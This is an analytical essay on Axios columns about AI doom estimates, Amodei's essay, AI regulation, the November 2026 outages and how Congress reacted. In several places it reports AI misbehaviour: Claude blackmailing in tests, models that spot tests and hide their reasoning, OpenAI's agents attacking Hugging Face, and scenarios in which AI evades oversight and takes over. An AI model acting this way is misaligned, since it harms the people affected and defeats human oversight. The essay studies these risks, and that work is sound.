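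### From disobedience to extinction

Models can act against their makers' wishes, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked a real company, Hugging Face. But VandeHei and Allen go further, imagining models that do what they want "based on what they calculate is their self-interest". There is little evidence that models have lasting self-interest. Anthropic looked for coherent hidden goals in Claude Opus 4 and found no significant signs of them.

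It is also unclear how independent agents must be to make money. Companies want agents that work for long stretches, but these agents could still ask permission before doing something irreversible. Even the "powerful AI" that Amodei defines in his essay would ask for clarification when it needed to. Companies are under pressure to supervise agents less because people are slow and expensive, but it is uncertain how far they will reduce supervision.

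Anthropic's testers could see the blackmail easily because Claude did not hide it. Later models may be harder to catch if they recognize tests and write down less of their reasoning, and there is now some evidence of both. Whether such a model could resist shutdown is a separate question. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report as finding that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would need to get much better at long-term planning and evading oversight, among other things.

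Competition discourages restraint. When the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President Vance whether the government could step in to stop a dangerous AI, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Yet companies sometimes accept the cost of safety measures. Amodei says Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models, though he fears rivals will save money by going without them.

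Even if all five premises are true, the argument has a gap. An AI that disobeys must also be able to defeat everyone who tries to stop it, and "What if they're right?" doesn't explain how it could. Axios suggests biological weapons or a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure, but only "in theory". Amodei thinks that millions of systems smarter than any Nobel laureate would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to, so for him the main uncertainty is whether they would.

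A rough calculation shows how much these uncertainties matter. Suppose extinction requires capable systems to acquire destructive aims, people to miss this until it is too late, and the systems to overcome all resistance. Someone who gives each step a 60 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets about 22 percent for all three, while someone who gives each step 20 percent gets 0.8 percent. Neither estimate is unreasonable, though they differ by a factor of 27.

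### What are the p(doom) figures worth?

The columns express the danger as p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity. In "What if they're right?", VandeHei and Allen give estimates of up to 20 percent for Elon Musk, 10 to 25 percent for Amodei, and about 10 percent for Lex Fridman, a podcaster and AI researcher. They ask, "Would you get on a plane at those odds?"

These figures are personal judgments. Airlines can calculate their accident rate by counting flights and crashes, but there is no comparable record of civilizations that built superintelligence. Axios reported that Hinton, who has put the chance at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone giving such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". The airline analogy shows that a 10 percent risk would be intolerable if it were real, but it doesn't make the estimate more reliable.

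The speakers aren't all giving odds for the same outcome either. In "The scariest AI reality", VandeHei and Allen quote Musk giving a 10 to 20 percent chance "that it goes bad". Elsewhere, Axios has described Amodei's range as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome", which could fall short of extinction.

The three people whose odds the columns give are also a selected group. VandeHei and Allen attribute the odds to "the very makers of AI", although only two of the three run AI companies. They add that at least 10 people have quit the biggest companies over grave concerns, but don't say how many equally well-informed people stayed. A different selection would give very different odds. Axios lists Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, at 99.99 percent, and says Yann LeCun, a prominent skeptic who founded AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust.

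Thomas, Weinstein-Raun and colleagues (2024) surveyed a broader group, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, the median answer was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Four differently worded questions gave similar results, though the median on one was 10 percent. The typical researcher was therefore less worried than Musk or Amodei in late 2023, but did not dismiss the risk. These are still guesses, and publishing papers on AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on civilization. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculative scenarios distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That objection is about priorities, so it would apply even if the estimates were accurate.

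In the February 2024 column, Scott Rosenberg, Axios's managing editor for technology, gave another reason for caution. He told VandeHei and Allen that prophets of doom and of utopia both think AI is unimaginably powerful, a view that puts their own work "at the center of the universe". He added that new technologies usually turn out to be big, but not as big as their makers promised. Quartz made a similar complaint about Amodei's 2026 essay, calling it a "positioning statement" that presented Anthropic as the only company worrying publicly.

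This is a good reason to discount what the makers say about their own importance, but it isn't direct evidence about the risk. It also applies less to people who quit their jobs over the risk. In the same column, Srinivas Narayanan, a vice president at OpenAI, answered the question of doom with "I just don't know," which is probably the most defensible answer.

### Does a small chance justify precaution?

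One could reply that the exact number hardly matters, because even a 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and people take expensive precautions against far smaller dangers. This is the best argument for the columns' conclusion that p(doom) "demands we pay attention", and it doesn't depend on Musk's figure.

The argument has limits, though. If a tiny probability were enough, almost any imaginable catastrophe would justify enormous spending, so there must be some reason to think the danger is credible. Models' misbehavior in tests and their rapid improvement probably meet that standard. Precautions can also be dangerous. Vance feared that if America paused and China did not, Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

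Amodei thinks a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept "quite significant costs" itself, but he wants stronger evidence before governments impose heavy burdens on people who doubt the danger. That distinction is sensible, and it implies that safety testing and interpretability research are worth funding whether the risk is 1 percent or 25 percent. The case for a long halt depends much more on how large the risk is, and on whether rivals would halt too.

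### What did the column take from Amodei's essay?

Amodei's essay makes a more careful case than the June 2025 columns. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appearing around 2027, equivalent to 50 million people more capable than any Nobel laureate. It might have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists might use it to kill on a huge scale, or a government or company might use it to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it might put many people out of work or change the world so fast that it caused unforeseen harm.

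Amodei argues that AI systems are so unpredictable that they will sometimes behave in persistent and destructive ways, and that the damage could grow with their abilities. Against people who think a model trained to obey could never turn on anyone, he cites the deception and blackmail that researchers have already seen. Others think disaster is inevitable because power helps with nearly every goal, so training on many goals will teach a model to seek it. He calls this a "vague conceptual argument" and replies that models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from text and need not pursue one narrow goal. His claim is weaker than theirs and easier to defend. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was "narrowing the window of potential actions" and striking down people who speak plainly.

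In "Anthropic's warning to the world", VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei's essay at length on jobs, national security, terrorism, authoritarian governments, AI companies and the lure of money. They leave out nearly all of his discussion of hostile AI, including his view that misalignment is not "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". They also omit almost all of his remedies, such as training a model's character with a written constitution or screening orders for synthetic genes, but keep his appeal to the wealthy to help. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the remedies were the better reason to read the essay.

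The column also makes him sound more certain than his essay does. VandeHei and Allen open with his warning of an imminent "real danger" that superhuman intelligence will cause civilization-level damage without quick intervention, but they omit his caveat that nothing in the essay is "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". They also say he has a "strong belief" that such AI will arrive within a year or two, but he called this only "a decent chance".

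The column changes the meaning of one quotation. Under "Rising terror threat", it quotes Amodei saying that most individual bad actors are disturbed and irrational. In his essay, that sentence is part of what he considers the best objection to his own fears, that such people may lack the patience or desire to carry out a biological attack even with AI's help. He is still worried, and calls this "very flimsy protection", but a reader of the column would not know that he had raised the objection. The column does include his bet that attacks would not follow as soon as they became possible.

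VandeHei and Allen mention that Amodei is optimistic, on certain conditions. But under "The bottom line" they join two of his gloomier sentences, from opposite ends of the essay, and leave out the hopeful statements that soon follow each one. After writing that he wants to "jolt people awake", Amodei says "our odds are good". After predicting that the coming years will be "impossibly hard", he says he has seen enough courage and nobility "to believe that we can win".

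## What do the columns say about Washington's readiness, and did political readers respond?

VandeHei and Allen have never thought Washington was ready for AI, but they have changed their minds about whether Washington could do anything about it. In November 2023 they wrote that nobody could restrain the technology. By November 2026 they wanted Congress to make AI the only short-term priority.

### From "It cannot" to a call for force

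"Myth of AI restraint" came out four days after OpenAI's board fired Altman. VandeHei and Allen presented the dispute as a fight between ethical "true believers" and people who wanted profit and progress, and they expected the second group to win. Altman returned as chief executive within days.

Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen asked whether anyone could constrain AI and, citing unnamed experts, answered, "It cannot." They wrote that companies were pouring trillions of dollars into the race and that Congress was too divided to handle such a complicated subject in an election year. Most people, they wrote, would enjoy the benefits and not worry about a future that might never come. They argued that even if American firms held back, China would not, and bad actors could still use open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. "Top AI architects" therefore expected no serious regulation.

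Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen he saw more need than ever for "rules of the road". They replied that Congress had too many conflicting proposals for any one of them to get far. They also raised the best counterexamples, noting that nuclear agreements slowed the spread of weapons, a treaty rescued the ozone layer, and aviation has guardrails, but they answered that with AI "there's no time to build consensus". This was the weakest step in their argument, because governments agreed on the ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, a little over two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Congress has now had three years to act on AI.

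"When reality shouts", from November 24, 2026, describes the same competitive trap as in 2023, but without the fatalism. VandeHei and Allen wrote that most leading AI companies would "gladly slow down a bit" and accept government oversight "with teeth" if their rivals did too. They now thought Trump's AI team or congressional leaders could get the companies out of the trap by forcing them. This position is more coherent than the earlier one, because if every company would prefer a common rule but none will go first, they need a regulator to impose it.

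The columnists' proposal still has little detail. They asked for "verifiable safety standards" without saying what a company would have to verify, who would check, or what would happen to a company that failed. They added that Trump's top cyber officials "privately agree with us", a claim readers have to take on trust.

### The race with China

In between, the columns treated AI mainly as a race that the government had to help win. Jake Sullivan told VandeHei and Allen in January 2025 that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. He said that, unlike atomic weapons or space technology, AI was being developed by private companies, outside government and its security clearances. He wanted "a new model of relationship" between the companies and the government, but could not yet say whether that meant regulation and some support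 or something more ambitious. He also said he was not "an AI doomer", and thought Trump should try to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework.

The columnists added that everyone they knew in a position of power in AI or government shared Sullivan's broad view of the stakes. Even if they are right, that agreement is little help in deciding what the government should do, because people who agree that AI matters enormously can want opposite policies. In the same column, they reported that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who was helping with Trump's transition, feared that Biden's officials would strangle startups by keeping AI in the hands of a few big companies.

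By June 2025 the language was starker. VandeHei and Allen wrote in their own voice that America would either keep its lead or face "the possibility of a world dominated by communist China". They presented the reasoning as a theory held by other people. According to this theory, China already has talent, political will and long-term investment, and lacks only the best chips. If it gained a decisive advantage in AI, American economic and military dominance would disappear. VandeHei and Allen used this fear to explain why the federal government had "scant interest in regulating AI".

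This is a useful account of how officials think, and the column goes on to make a good criticism of Trump. Export controls on chips work only if Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan join in at some cost to their own companies, and his tariffs had given them reason to reconsider. But VandeHei and Allen did not ask whether a lead would be as decisive as the theory assumes. Five months earlier they had written that there "won't be one winner", because other countries would soon match any huge advance. If that is right, a short delay for safety testing would hurt America much less than the June column implies.

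### Altman's New Deal and its critics

The April 2026 column on Altman goes further into what government might actually do. As Axios presented them, three of OpenAI's proposals deal with money:

- **A public wealth fund.** AI companies would supply part of the starting capital. The fund would buy long-term assets, including stakes in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and every citizen would have a direct stake in the growth.
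- **Taxes on automated labor.** Payroll taxes shrink if machines replace paid workers, so OpenAI suggested relying more on capital gains and corporate income, and floated taxes "related to automated labor".
- **An automatic safety net.** When measures of AI displacement passed a preset threshold, unemployment benefits, wage insurance and cash assistance would rise temporarily. They would phase out once conditions stabilized.

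The third idea is attractive because Congress is slow, but it needs a reliable measure of how many jobs AI has destroyed. Even with payroll records for millions of workers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not establish that AI had caused the gap they found among young people. A trigger based on ordinary unemployment would be easier to run, though it would pay out in any recession.

The plan's critics mostly doubted that OpenAI would fight for it. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that changes this large would need heavy political work, and that without it the document was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said she had heard the same ideas at nine Senate forums on AI in 2023 and 2024. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats*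 complained that OpenAI had written the plan for a party that might soon control Congress, and that the plan's proposed "right to AI" would also help OpenAI find more paying subscribers.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, made the criticism that is easiest to check. He liked the document's suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. But he told Goldman that Leading the Future, a political action committee whose biggest donor was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. VandeHei and Allen told readers that the plan was a play "to shape regulation before regulation shapes them", but they didn't mention the committee, which is the best evidence for that claim.

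The word "nihilism" now looks too strong. By September, OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). A company may want such requirements partly because one federal law is easier to comply with than several state laws.

### Were there really no disclosure rules?

"We've been warned" opened with six facts and the promise "No hyperbole." One was that AI companies were becoming less transparent as their models became more powerful. VandeHei and Allen cited a Stanford transparency index on which the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. They also claimed that the federal government "requires zero transparency" and that there are "no meaningful requirements to disclose details of how models are trained".

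The first claim is about right, since Congress had passed no general law of this kind. The second is too broad, because by April 29, 2026 at least three relevant laws were in force:

- **The EU's AI Act:** Since August 2025, companies releasing new general-purpose models in Europe have had to publish a summary of the content they used for training and keep technical documentation for regulators.
- **California's AB 2013:** Since January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to post a high-level description of their training data.
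- **California's SB 53:** Also since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. This law covers safety more than training.

New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act, the law Bores sponsored, but it was not due to take effect until 2027.

VandeHei and Allen could defend themselves with the word "meaningful", since the requirements were new and fairly weak. A summary of the data reveals little about how a company trained its model, and the European Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026. Still, a reader of the column would conclude that the requirements did not exist, and adding the word "federal" would have fixed the sentence.

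### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large computer systems failed within a week. VandeHei and Allen wrote about the failures three times in seven days, and their explanation changed.

On November 18, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in "Trust, but prepare" that the "most likely answer" was a first wave of unintended consequences of powerful AI. They listed a mix of causes, including routine updates, rushed repairs of flaws that AI had found, and actual attacks. They advised people to keep some cash and emergency supplies at home, but not to panic. On November 22, they wrote that most of the malfunctions "appear to have resulted" from efforts to secure systems against future attacks. Two days later, in "When reality shouts", they called AI's danger "a *today* problem" and listed "near-daily glitches at airports or banks" as the first sign of it.

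The most useful check is the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The table combines the causes from that report with the column's account of the air-traffic failure.

| Date | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 11 | Microsoft 365 | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
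| Nov 13 | Federal Aviation Administration network | Replacement of copper wires with fiber, which overwhelmed old equipment |
| Nov 16 | JPMorgan Chase payments | A software bug |
| Nov 17 | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| Nov 17 | A classified National Security Agency (NSA) network | Maintenance; the intelligence director blamed security patches |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft also said AI had not caused its outage but did not explain what the summer fix was for.

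Only the NSA failure has a clear public connection to AI. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that after agencies patched those flaws, some systems did "not come back up". On November 18 the columnists also cited a Washington Sun report that banking executives and NSA officials had told lawmakers rushed patching contributed to some of the outages. The public evidence therefore supports a claim about "some" outages. The columnists wrote "most" on November 22, which may rest on what insiders told them, but outsiders can't confirm it.

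The sentence of November 24 is harder to defend. VandeHei and Allen were arguing that AI companies had built something they may be unable to control. A botched wiring job at the aviation agency has no bearing on that, even if glitches caused by hurrying to fix flaws that AI finds could be called an effect of AI. The column, which also urges leaders to "level with the American public", appeared five days after Grantham-Philips and colleagues had reported the government's view that there was "zero" sign of a link or an attack.

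VandeHei and Allen had better evidence available from their November 18 column, which reported that Google had, for the first time, found attackers using AI to look for weaknesses and launch attacks with no human involved. The column also described hackers spoiling millions of dollars' worth of food by breaking into supermarket refrigerators across Europe, but didn't say they used AI.

More disruption seems likely. Clayton expected it to continue because of updates to AI models and computing (Parks, 2026, *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’*). Bridgewater, the hedge fund quoted on November 22, was investing on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within a year. A year without such an attack would not show that the estimate was wrong, since Bridgewater considered that outcome twice as likely as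 an attack.

The November 22 column is gloomier about the government's readiness than the one that followed. VandeHei and Allen described an understaffed government with little AI expertise, and a White House task force "scrambling" to understand the danger. Trump had just replaced his national cyber director, a former Republican Party official, with the Pentagon's chief information officer, whom they considered better qualified. But they wrote that even a government full of experts could not reliably secure so many systems. If they are right, the mobilization they called for two days later cannot prevent most failures, and some of the money should go toward recovering from them quickly.

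### Who cited the columns?

Barack Obama is the best documented example of a prominent politician sharing one of the columns. On May 30, 2025, two days after "White-collar bloodbath", he posted links to two articles, the first being the Axios interview with Amodei. According to *Barack Obama and Steve Bannon agree on something* (2025), an article reposted on a blog, he had nearly 130 million followers. Alfapress' *Barack Obama warns* quotes the post in slightly different words, but in both versions Obama said the articles described AI's "rapidly accelerating impact" on jobs and the economy.

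This shows that the column reached a former president and that he thought others should read it. But he had been out of office for more than eight years, and his post proposed no policy.

In October 2025, Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, which warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. The report is a possible sign of influence in Congress because its subject overlaps with the May column's. But many outlets had repeated Amodei's forecast by then, and Sanders had been attacking large companies over jobs for decades. Even a footnote to Axios would show only where his staff had found a quotation.

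The columns also circulate among people who follow politics closely. The aggregator Political Wire excerpted the November 22 column the same day, under the headline *Brace for More Outages* (2026). It reproduced the claim that more than 50 leaders were "unanimous" about coming cyberattacks, but omitted the column's later caveat, which attributed most of the recent failures to security work. The excerpt is evidence of circulation, which is easier to demonstrate than influence.

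### What moved Congress in September 2026

The best evidence about the columns' influence comes from an event they did not cause. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, resigned with a post on X. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. In "The AI twilight zone", VandeHei and Allen reported that the post had 142 million views on X. They also acknowledged that Amodei and many others had "issued similar warnings to us for years".

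*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, then called for urgent action. Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill requiring a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, and Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Reuters found that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by AI company staff and included lawmakers who rarely pressed the issue.

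The columns alone probably did not alarm Congress, since it took a post by Coxon, a junior employee, to do so. VandeHei and Allen attribute the post's effect to his tone and timing. Coxon also gave up his equity, which made it harder to accuse him of marketing, and a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with him. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and the midterm elections were eight weeks away. The columns may have made some readers in Congress more willing to believe Coxon, but none of the members whom Solender quotes mentions them.

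Coxon's effect is also easy to exaggerate. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits his letter with bringing three senators together on one bill. The senators appear to be Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, whose joint bill Cruz mentioned that week. But Thune had told Reuters in late July, well before the resignation, that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while".

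The panic did not quickly lead to legislation either. The House had four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote only on a narrow bill about data centers. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually undermine a person's credibility, so the kind of alarm the columns relay made at least one political reader less willing to listen.

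### The White House accord and the 2023 forecast

*What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reports that as late as mid-September, Trump had largely dismissed worries about AI as fearmongering. On September 29 he hosted AI executives at the White House and announced an accord on "super intelligence", which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains is his preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord.

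Under the one-page document, companies accept four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "police yourselves" and presented the accord as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. Amodei signed but called it only "a start". Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

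The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what the companies have now promised. By December 31, each will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

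The accord falls well short of the "oversight with teeth" that VandeHei and Allen wanted, since each company hires its own auditor and faces no stated penalty. But it weakens their November 24 complaint that there was "no mechanism" to bring the right people together. The accord was eight weeks old by then, and two days earlier they had mentioned the White House task force responsible for it.

The 2023 forecast of no serious regulation has held up well at the federal level. It has held up less well elsewhere, because the EU, California and New York passed laws, though one could argue that those laws are too weak. The broader claim that nobody would show restraint was wrong in at least one case, which VandeHei and Allen reported themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public and gave access to just over 40 organizations so they could repair their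 systems first. No regulator had required this, and The New Republic found it troubling that a single company had decided who would get what the magazine called a uniquely powerful hacking tool.

Congress may soon test the forecast again. In September, many Democrats said they would take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority, and Joe Morelle of New York wanted it to be one of the party's top priorities. By November 22, Allen (2026) was writing about "the incoming Democratic Congress" in *AI's 2027 reckoning*, but the first policy he mentioned for it was a cap on credit card interest rates.
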